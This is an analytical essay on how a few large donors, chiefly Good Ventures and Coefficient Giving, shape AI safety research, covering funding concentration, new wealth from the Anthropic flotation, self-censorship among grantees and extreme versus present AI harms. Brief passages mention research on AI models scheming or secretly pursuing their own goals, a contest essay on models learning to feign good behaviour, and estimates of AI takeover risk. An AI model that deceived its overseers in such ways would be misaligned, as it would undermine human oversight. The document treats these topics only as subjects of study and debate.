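Good Ventures said its leaders had limited attention, and that it wanted a more manageable number of strategies that they believed in and had time to engage with. Moskovitz added in the discussion that every cause took some of his energy, which he found harder to give where he lacked conviction. He thought he could be persuaded to fund insect welfare, for example, but would rather somebody who felt strongly about it took over. Some readers considered "limited capacity" a euphemism for not thinking the work valuable.

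Both explanations may be true, and the difference hardly matters to a grantee who has been dropped. A funder can end a line of research without judging it worthless, just because the donor behind the funder has limited patience for defending the work. This would matter little in a field with ten large donors.

Other donors replaced some of the money. Longview opened its fund for digital minds, and assessors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025. Open Philanthropy said in late 2024 that over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Outsiders can't work out what fraction of the lost funding this replaced, because Good Ventures published neither a list of the groups it stopped funding nor the amounts involved.

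### The argument about reputation

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, has a less charitable explanation. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises a podcast in which Habryka argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this constrained Open Philanthropy. Because staff couldn't easily talk to Good Ventures about exceptions, a grant's risk of embarrassment had to be *obviously* low, not just low. Work that looked odd from outside but was harmless on inspection would then miss out on funding, even if everyone who had inspected it approved.

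In earlier written exchanges, Habryka had also argued that Open Philanthropy's staff need a good relationship with their main donor, and that repeated disagreement would strain it. He therefore expected their estimates of a project's value to be least reliable where the donor had strong feelings about reputation. If that is right, the donor's preferences affect the research as well as the final decision, and the public analysis will look more independent than it is.

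Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had helped to create its own dominance. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants partly to bring in more donors, and said that Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for this work and discouraged him from doing it. Another participant replied that Jaan Tallinn could already fund it, and that a programme funded by Open Philanthropy wouldn't have been very independent. Moskovitz sympathised with Habryka, regretted the lost time, and agreed that having Good Ventures as the sole funder made it harder for the field to become more varied.

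Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, answered criticism of this kind in late 2024. He wrote that the organisation had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses any catastrophic risk. He said its grantees often argued with each other and sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. He also wrote that most outside guesses about why it had rejected someone were wrong, and that Good Ventures was among the most flexible of the AI funders Open Philanthropy advised. He accepted that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, but said other donors had millions of dollars ready for such work and too few promising projects to fund.

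The list of dissenters it funded is a good answer to anyone who thinks Open Philanthropy funded only people who agreed with it. It answers Habryka less well, because a funder can support an economist who thinks AI risk is nonsense and still avoid a group that might embarrass it in a newspaper. Finding out which harmless but awkward projects went unfunded would require the rejected applications and the ideas that staff never wrote up, and only Coefficient has those. TimothyTelleenLawton warns that the podcast was one-sided, since Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of a guest.

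Part of the dispute was over Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Habryka guessed it was about 95%, which Muehlhauser denied. Later figures fall between their positions. In its 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving reported directing over $1 billion that year, up by more than half from 2024. Over $200 million of this came from other donors, more than double the 2024 amount. These figures imply that other donors supplied roughly 10–15% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Habryka discounted grants that other donors would have made anyway, so his figure should be higher than a simple count. By either measure, Good Ventures was by far the largest source.

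Much of the 2024 policy has since softened. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to support work on digital minds and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups, case by case. In 2026, $3 million of Moskovitz's money reached Lightcone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so his views and his advisers' views had evidently not excluded his best-known critic permanently. But the groups concerned had spent more than a year looking for other support, and some of them couldn't have known that the policy would change.

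### Being short of staff can shape a field too

When one funder dominates a field, its hiring difficulties can leave work unfunded even if it considers that work valuable. Coefficient says it was slow to act on its view that better AI systems had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for such research in the meantime. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Coefficient, blamed a shortage of grantmakers, though he was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for money. When the technical team tripled in size, its grants rose from about $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025.

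Coefficient Giving also recruits founders for projects it wants. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for work on problems that "no one owns", offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. A single $20 million grant would be twice the size of Astralis's entire call. The programme will probably produce useful work that nobody else would have funded, but it also gives Coefficient's list of neglected problems more weight than any other list.

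Coefficient turned down a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety group. In a postmortem quoted by *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the group's founder wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rejected applicant is not a neutral witness, but founders who share this belief will design their projects to suit Coefficient, so even the applications it never sees will reflect its views.

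### Coefficient's case for more funders

Coefficient has been arguing for more competing funders since at least 2025. In an appeal that October, it conceded that it and Good Ventures held a concentrated share of the field's money and were likely to have blind spots. It also said it could usually direct outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant in AI safety. If so, this is a rough measure of the good lost to concentration, since moving a dollar from that marginal grant to a project Good Ventures won't fund would do several times as much good. But Coefficient was recruiting donors when it made the estimate, which applies only to the next few grants and should fall as new donors fund the best projects.

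Part of the advantage comes from who is giving. A conservative policy group is more credible with an identifiably conservative donor, and a European one with a European donor. Many organisations also limit Good Ventures to a minority of their budget, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept roughly a dollar more from Good Ventures. This is the opposite of what happens in the two-risk model. A small funder that picks such an organisation can therefore direct some of Good Ventures' money as well as its own.

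### How much new money is coming?

Several easily confused estimates of the coming AI wealth appeared in 2026. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe expected the initial public offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The Economist put the total at $430 billion. Forbes estimated that roughly $300 billion would flow into philanthropy over several years, as Fortune (2026) reported. All of these are total sums that donors might eventually give away.

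Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave Smith an estimate of about $40 billion in annual spending, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The estimate assumes that donors spend 10% of their assets a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* questions this assumption and predicts that the new donors will behave like earlier ones and spend closer to the legal minimum. For American private foundations, the minimum is generally 5% a year, which would be $18.5 billion on Ransohoff's total. Donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities, have no minimum.

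Berger's figure also covers every cause. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI risk, that would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expects to commit to AI risk in 2026. If donors spent only the legal minimum and gave 1% of that to AI risk, it would be $185 million, and Coefficient would still dominate. Both are plausible, so the headline figures are little help in predicting whether the field will become more varied.

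Anthropic's flotation made part of this wealth real. The company listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and a combined share sale and private placement valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, each of the seven co-founders is now worth over $20 billion. All of them have pledged to give away 80% of their stake, so together their pledges are worth at least $112 billion. Many articles earlier in the year gave a figure of $37.8 billion, which was based on Anthropic's February valuation.

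Each co-founder has thus pledged at least $16 billion. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had about $21 billion left in late 2025, counting his fortune and their foundation. On paper, the field could soon have seven more donors nearly as rich as Moskovitz and Tuna, on whom it now depends.

Very little of this is cash yet. The co-founders sold about 23 million shares in the IPO, worth $1.9 billion at the offer price, and the pledges don't appear to be legally binding. Before the IPO, Stan (2026) warned in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' share prices.

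Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would cut the co-founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so the older funders might have to cut back at the same time. (Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle.) Another commenter suggested that losing this money might not matter much, since AI safety would need it less urgently if AI had stalled.

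The field lost a major donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a large giver as FTX rose, and Moskovitz had felt that a more plural field was coming. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Groups that had expanded because of that money then had to compete for the remaining funding.

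### Would the new donors think alike?

People who became rich at the same AI company may be seven donors with one opinion. They chose to build advanced AI because they thought a careful company could do it well. That belief fits easily with paying for technical research and much less easily with paying for a campaign to stop development. Critics in the effective altruism community fear that Anthropic money will swamp the field with technical research while advocacy stays poor. (Whether donors should fund groups that judge their own company is a separate problem.)

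There is some evidence that AI company staff have varied interests. Fortune reports that a campaign for farm animals through the charity FarmKind raised $2.3 million, and that its organisers arranged dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming. This shows that staff care about more than AI, but not that they disagree about AI risk. Farm animals are also one of Coefficient's oldest causes. In *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), Semafor expected tens of billions of dollars to go to the effective altruism movement, which would give its existing causes much more money without adding many new ones.

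Anthropic's staff don't all agree about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, spoke outside the company's headquarters on the day of the flotation and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. But employees who object that strongly are more likely to leave early, and those who leave early usually have less stock to give away, so the money will tend to belong to people who were comfortable enough to stay.

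New donors' advisers may matter more than the donors' own opinions. Few newly rich engineers will investigate grants themselves, and by one estimate from inside Coefficient, only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient offers free advice to anyone who wants to give a significant amount, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had always meant Coefficient's research to be shared infrastructure for donors with similar principles. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired one of Coefficient's senior staff, though to work on disease. Even if new donors hire their own advisers, those advisers could have trained at Coefficient and trust the same grantees.

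Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is becoming "the Anthropic Foundation" and says he has no idea how much its potential donors will give, because they are just a group of individuals. Advising donors also doesn't mean controlling them. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that the other donors his organisation advised turned down most of its recommendations. Those donors chose independently among the projects they were offered, but an adviser can't recommend a project it never investigates. Adding donors doesn't correct that error, as in the example of three funders with one adviser.

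A separate adviser with a different view of the risks could therefore add more variety than another billionaire who relies on Coefficient's advice. With only $20 million a year, an adviser who believed that the main risk was concentration of power, or who looked for applicants in Nairobi and Jakarta, could fund work that might otherwise wait indefinitely for the dominant funder to hire someone who understood it.

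## Do funders' views shape what researchers study and believe?

A funder can fill a field with people who agree with it without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 200 graduates want to work on AI risk, and half of them think loss of control is the main danger. A funder that shares this view pays for 50 research posts and gives 40 of them to people from that half. If nobody changes their mind, a survey of working researchers five years later will find that 80% consider loss of control the main danger, and the funder can cite this as expert support for its view.

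To find out whether money changes beliefs, someone would have to record people's views before they entered the field and again some years later, including the views of those who sought funding and didn't get it. No such study of AI risk seems to exist. There is some evidence on narrower questions: whether researchers move to subjects that attract funding, whether organisations hire people who already share the funder's outlook, and whether grantees keep criticism to themselves.

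### What it takes to move a researcher

The best evidence on whether money redirects researchers comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied calls for proposals in which the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for work on a named subject. He compared each call with scientists' earlier work to measure how far it was from their usual subjects, and looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. Scientists did respond to money, but it took a substantial amount to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

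If AI researchers are similar, a funder will have more influence by choosing who enters the field than by trying to persuade professors to change subject, because a graduate has no laboratory or reputation to abandon. Applications to MATS, a training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and a small circle of like-minded donors pays for much of this training. What mentors in such programmes work on could therefore matter more than the wording of any call for proposals.

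But Myers's result probably overstates the cost of redirecting people who work on AI. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment and years of new samples, whereas someone who tests models for deception can use the same computers to start testing them for hacking ability. Medical scientists can also more easily refuse to change subject, because they have a large public funder that supports many subjects. In AI safety, one funder supplies a large share of the money.

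The most disputed example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what an AI model does by examining its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In a more lighthearted 2024 account of its appeal to academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work in the area, listed free pizza, students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

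Hendrycks has research priorities of his own, and neither remark is a measurement. Student demand may be another cause, since Transformer reports that it pushed some of the professors into the subject. Those students could have become interested because they read impressive papers. A better test of the grantmakers' influence would be whether researchers who won interpretability grants moved into the subject more often than similar applicants who narrowly missed out.

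### Money and papers out of step

A dataset compiled in 2026 seems at first to contradict Hendrycks. It covers 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including 79 itemised grants worth about $764 million, and compares the grants in each area with the number of preprints. Interpretability had received only about $1 million, yet the number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The area had about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field's average. In governance, by contrast, funding outpaced papers, with annual grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

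Research takes time, so if a funder successfully steered researchers towards a subject, funding for that subject would rise before the number of papers did, as happened in governance. If money and papers had risen together, funders could have been following the researchers.

The interpretability figure is also misleading. The dataset assigns each grant to one area, and the largest area, with $326 million, is field-building, which includes training programmes and fellowships. If a fellow spends six months on interpretability, any resulting papers count towards interpretability, but the funding counts as field-building. AI companies also pay for a good deal of interpretability research from their own budgets, which doesn't show up in grant totals. The count of papers depends heavily on search terms. An earlier search included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched so much ordinary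 machine learning research that removing it cut the total severalfold.

According to the dataset, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. If so, private donors' opinions should matter less than they used to. But the dataset's itemised figures total about $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments since the field began, so governments can be ahead only in recent years.

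Even the recent lead disappears once Coefficient Giving's own figures are included. The dataset lists about $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, but Coefficient reports $519 million for 2024 and 2025 alone. Some of the government money is also less than it seems. Canada's $36.5 million is a five-year budget, and $5 million of the $20 million listed under the US National Science Foundation came from Open Philanthropy.

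The dataset is only weak evidence against the idea that funders steer research. It shows that subjects can grow without grants that name them, which makes the crudest version of that idea hard to believe. Its compiler concedes that any explanation of why funding and paper counts changed as they did is interpretation.

Good Ventures' withdrawal from several subjects in 2024 could provide a better test. If researchers on digital minds who had relied on Good Ventures then moved to subjects it still funded, while colleagues with other donors kept studying digital minds, the withdrawal would be the likely cause. Outsiders can't run this test because Good Ventures never published a list of the affected groups.

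### How a community comes to share a view

The fullest account of how ideas spread through the field is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in *First Monday* in 2024. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

Ahmed and her colleagues examined four channels through which the community forms and passes on its ideas: online community-building (including web forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. The study opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time, she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At each step, she meets people who already take the ideas from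 the previous step for granted.

Funders can support all of these channels. Ahmed and her colleagues point to the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange's grantmaking arm, whose grants in 2022 strengthened the community and spread its ideas to a wider public. The community continued after the fund closed.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, calls the study an ethnography and draws from it a warning about monoculture. People in a close network that relies on trust and reputation may stop checking what everybody believes. The code would require researchers to document their methods and share their materials so that outsiders could challenge the results. That should help with errors in published work, but it can't do much about questions that nobody funds.

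A qualitative study like Ahmed's can show that these channels exist, how ideas move through them and what members accept as good evidence. It can't show how many researchers would hold different views if the money had come from someone else. The imagined student, for instance, read *Superintelligence* before she took a job or applied for a grant. A donor may have paid for the campus group, but she might have found the book in a library without the group.

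The study also has no comparison group, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. Researchers who study discrimination by AI systems, for example, also have their own conferences, vocabulary and donors. Without a comparison, it's hard to tell which habits are peculiar to AI safety and which are common to most academic fields.

In their introduction to the First Monday special issue, editors Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what mainstream computer science can publish, as Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. A special issue with that premise will tend to attract authors who share it, much as a grant programme does, though this doesn't make Ahmed's findings wrong.

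### Hiring people one already knows

Organisations that depend on the same donors often hire from the same small group of people. According to Transformer, METR has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of a research centre whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for the agent foundations group Dovetail, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to investigate a stranger.

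Altair's reason is practical. In a small field with urgent work to do, a trusted recommendation saves weeks, and the person he knows may well be the best candidate. It also isn't suspicious that people at an AI safety group worry about AI, just as it isn't suspicious that a cancer charity hires people who want to cure cancer. The charity's hiring would be a problem only if it refused to hire anyone who doubted its favourite theory of what causes the disease.

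Researchers could test whether network hiring distorts research by giving the same data to people hired through friends and people hired through anonymous applications, then comparing their conclusions. Nobody appears to have tried this. A 2025 paper on scheming, the possibility that AI models secretly pursue goals of their own, gives a weaker warning. It notes that a small, overlapping set of people had written most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour, and compares this with research on ape language some 50 years earlier, when scientists read too much into what the animals did.

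That paper's explanation was that people who sincerely fear rogue AI will be inclined to see signs of it. They would be just as inclined to if their money came from a neutral lottery. Funders do control whether anyone has a budget to repeat the experiments and look for more mundane explanations.

### When grantees keep quiet

Self-censorship can distort the published evidence even if every paper is honest. Suppose 20 teams test how dangerous voice cloning is, and ten find serious danger while ten find very little. Their funder has said that voice cloning is a grave threat, so five of the teams that found little danger decide not to publish. Readers then see ten alarming results and five reassuring ones. The funder didn't ask anyone to withhold results and may never learn that some teams did.

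The best-documented complaint of this kind in the study of extreme risks concerns a published paper, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), which criticised the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and both institutes had ties to the field's main donors.

Cremer and Kemp objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, which values transforming people into more capable, longer-lived beings; total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of wellbeing; and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the distant future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew from such ideas a definition of existential risk under which both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological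 progress are existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would accept this, and thought it risky to base the study of human extinction on a minority's vision of the future.

They also noted that the approach seemed to appeal to key funders, and that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. This shows that rich donors and the field's founders agreed, but not who persuaded whom. Bostrom published his first papers on existential risk in 2002 and 2003, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, so the researchers probably influenced the funders, at least at the start.

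Money may still have helped the approach stay dominant. Cremer and Kemp found that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations in total, while a paper proposing a rival framework had 24. They called the comparison imperfect. The rival paper appeared only in 2018, so it had less time to be cited.

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, Cremer described how people reacted to drafts of the paper. The published text was the 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Some said privately that criticising the movement's central figures would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open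 Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

Several funders quickly said that they didn't want to discourage criticism of effective altruism. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to fund or encourage detailed critical work on its ideas. The head of EA Funds said it was also interested in funding such critiques. A reply on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted its displeasure "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and that discouraging such work could do substantial harm.

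These replies are good evidence that the funders didn't intend to punish critics, but they came after publication, when the senior scholars had already acted on their fears. Researchers who depend on a funder have to guess what it will tolerate, and cautious ones will assume it tolerates less than it does. A public promise to fund critics helps only if researchers hear it and believe it before they decide what to write.

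One commenter, using the name Rubi, thought reviewers were hostile because the paper was poorly argued, and would have objected whatever its conclusions. In Rubi's view, it covered too many topics and skipped obvious counterarguments. For example, it barely discussed why one might speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, or how a democracy could represent people not yet born. Cremer replied that the paper set out unanswered questions, as a research agenda does, and that no other work in the field had to answer every hypothetical objection.

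Rubi also argued that funders should eventually stop supporting people who consistently argue badly, but said this paper came nowhere near justifying that. Others replied that a funder can't easily separate its judgement of quality from its dislike of a conclusion. An outside reviewer with no stake in the conclusion would probably separate the two better than the funder's own staff.

One dispute can't show how common self-censorship is. Cremer and Kemp had an unusually bad experience and described it publicly, while people who abandoned similar papers left no record. An anonymous survey could measure how many researchers say they withheld a finding or a criticism in the past year because of a funder, and compare them with researchers in a field with many donors. *Democratising Risk* was republished as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

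There is also some evidence that grantees will criticise their funders. Transformer described the dangers of a tight circle of donors and researchers in an article that disclosed Coefficient as its main funder. Muehlhauser also reports that some grantees dispute Open Philanthropy's basic premises.

Independent grants can also free researchers from the stricter control of AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". A researcher who leaves an AI company for a nonprofit may still worry about the next grant, but most grantmakers have no power to review her papers before they come out.

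### Paying people to disagree

In 2023, Open Philanthropy tried a direct remedy, the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest attracted 135 entries and that six winners shared $225,000.

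The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to very different essays. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, people would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would be high. Because rates were low, the three concluded that either transformative AI was further off or the markets were badly wrong. Quintin Pope criticised an analogy between AI training and human evolution. He argued that humans advanced suddenly because culture let each generation build on the last, and that this gives no reason to expect AI abilities to leap ahead of developers' control.

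David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 each. Wheaton put the chance that a model would by default learn to feign good behaviour at under 1%, partly because it would probably understand what its trainers wanted before it formed long-term goals. Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from how often comparable events have happened. The two $25,000 prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates, who argued that properly accounting for uncertainty makes low-risk futures more likely than the usual averages suggest.

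All six winning essays argued that the danger was smaller or further away than many of the funder's staff believed, so the judges evidently rewarded disagreement. The judges didn't endorse every argument, and Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners.

The contest was much less open to people who thought Open Philanthropy was asking the wrong question. Entrants could argue that the chance of catastrophe was 1% instead of 10%, but the subject left little room to argue that reducing discrimination deserved the money more, or that the public should help choose the priorities. It also left little room for Cremer and Kemp's main objections.

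Schukraft did not report any change in grantmaking as a result of the essays. The grant record, Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), doesn't mention one either, though it repeats the aim of influencing the organisation's views. The announcement may have come too early to report a change, since the awards date from August and the results from September. Coefficient's spending on AI has grown enormously since then, but this doesn't prove that it ignored the winners, because it could have lowered its estimate of the risk and still found more projects worth funding as AI systems improved. Outsiders could judge the essays' influence if Coefficient had published its estimates from before and after reading the entries, and said which grants it made or declined as a result.

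The prize money was also modest. It averaged about $1,700 for each of the 135 entries, which might pay for a week or two of a researcher's time. Some academics can write a good essay for that because they already have a university salary, but an independent sceptic can't build a career on it.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the organisation's view of AI. In the tournament, people with strong forecasting records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists in AI risk put it at 3%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's research over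 three years. That is 21 times the combined prize money for the contest and the tournament, and it pays for salaries, so the forecasters can keep testing the funder's view.

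## Does putting extreme risks first take money and attention from present harms?

Critics who want present harms to come first often care less about how likely extinction is than about what the fear of it displaces. They make two claims, often together. One is that money spent on extreme risks would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination, surveillance or fraud. The other is that talk of extinction distracts the public, journalists and legislators from those problems. Either claim could be true without the other, because a foundation can double its grants for research on loss of control without press coverage, and a frightening story can dominate the news for a week without changing what funders support.

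### Extreme risks first, present harms first, or neither

Coefficient Giving puts extreme risks first because of their scale and because few others fund work on them. If AI had a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today, the expected loss would be eight million lives. As for neglect, Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics has been unusually successful for a young field at getting policy attention, and that government documents on AI very commonly include long sections on ethics. A funder could conclude that discrimination already gets policymakers' attention and that its next dollar would do more elsewhere.

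AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, takes the opposite view. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects how longtermists rank them. If one multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now. Researchers get figures like that 1% by asking experts to guess about something that has never happened.

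Investigators can identify the people who suffer present harms. A job applicant rejected by biased software can show that they were rejected, and a court can decide who was responsible. Loi and colleagues add that a larger benefit elsewhere cannot offset violations of dignity and basic rights.

The figure of eight million lives is a partial answer to this, since it includes only people already born. But the 0.1% is still a guess. And a donor who thinks nothing can outweigh basic rights would still have a reason to fund audits of hiring software, however high the estimate of extinction risk.

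AlgorithmWatch's political argument is weaker. Loi and colleagues contend that a focus on extreme risks suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. That may be true of grants for technical alignment research. But Jaan Tallinn wants speed limits on AI development, and PauseAI wants to halt the most advanced work. Either policy would cost the companies far more than a bias audit.

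The group's own projects are examples of what funders would pay for if they followed its ranking. Its staff develop methods for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights. They also tested chatbots before elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates. Its journalists investigate data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI.

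Other people refuse to choose between present harms and extreme risks, partly because present systems may make extreme risks worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests several ways existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. Loi and colleagues describe a similar route, in which human rights violations erode democracy and a divided society then fails to cooperate against a catastrophe. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster from misaligned AI.

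The same institutions and methods can also address both present harms and extreme risks. An inspector with the power to demand a company's test records could check on the same visit whether its AI systems discriminate and whether they help people make weapons. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

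An editorial writer can worry about both extreme risks and present harms, but a grantmaker with $1 million left still has to choose between two applications, unless one of them helps with both problems. Loi and colleagues also doubt that people focused on extreme risks can cooperate with people focused on present harms while the first group treats extinction as categorically more important.

### Where the money would otherwise have gone

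Humanity AI, the coalition of ten foundations, is the main counterweight to Coefficient. It has committed $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, compared with the $351 million Coefficient committed in 2025. "Security" is one of its priorities, but the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* gives driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples, not stolen models or engineered pathogens.

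Some of the money goes through a pooled fund, and each foundation also makes its own grants. These foundations already supported work on the arts, labour, education and democracy, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the $500 million is additional.

The pooled fund started small, with $8 million for its first grantees and $10 million for a later open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which will research policy on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI. Another $3 million went to a project that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how communities can direct the use of AI. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research in November 2025 was twice the total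 announced.

Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call in September to American nonprofits working on education, labour or culture. The people whom AI affects most must define the goals and drive the work, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*. Where a project relies on AI models, the fund gives priority to those that anyone can download. Many people who worry about extreme risks would rather restrict the release of powerful models, so the two kinds of funder can work against each other. (A classroom project with a small open model adds almost nothing to the danger.)

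Other large commitments fit neither ranking well. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to widen access to AI, with 40% for education, 40% for health care, and 10% each for agriculture and for digital work such as collecting language data. Access is uneven partly because speech recognition fails less than 6% of the time for English speakers but over ten times as often for speakers of Yoruba, a major West African language (Los Angeles Times, *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access*, 2026). *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes another commitment, Current AI, which opened in 2025 with $400 million to steer AI towards the public interest and hopes to reach $2.5 billion over five years.

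| Funder | Commitment | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 | Extreme risks |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million in its 2026 main round | Extreme risks |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Present harms and public influence over AI |
| Current AI | $400 million at launch | AI in the public interest |
| Gates Foundation | $1 billion over two years | Access to AI in poorer communities |

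Whether work on extreme risks or present harms looks better funded depends partly on how one classifies the Gates Foundation. Its spending on AI in schools and clinics is meant to address unequal access, which affects people today, but this is different from protecting people from harm caused by AI.

These totals can't show that one side takes money from the other, because spending on extreme risks takes money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. Loi and colleagues say that speculation about future disasters redirects resources from today's harms, but their main evidence is that Open Philanthropy spent $336 million on AI safety. That figure comes from a 2023 LessWrong post, according to a note in the web version of their paper.

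Among the biggest donors, putting extreme risks first doesn't seem to take much money or attention from present harms. Coefficient compares AI with causes such as malaria and farm animal welfare, so if it lost interest in extreme risks, much of the money would probably go to those causes rather than to audits of hiring software. Humanity AI's members are just as unlikely to have funded work on extreme risks instead. One member, Siegel Family Endowment, says in *Who Controls AI?* that it makes its grants because it believes the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in shaping its future. A donor with that motive wouldn't obviously have given the money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute otherwise.

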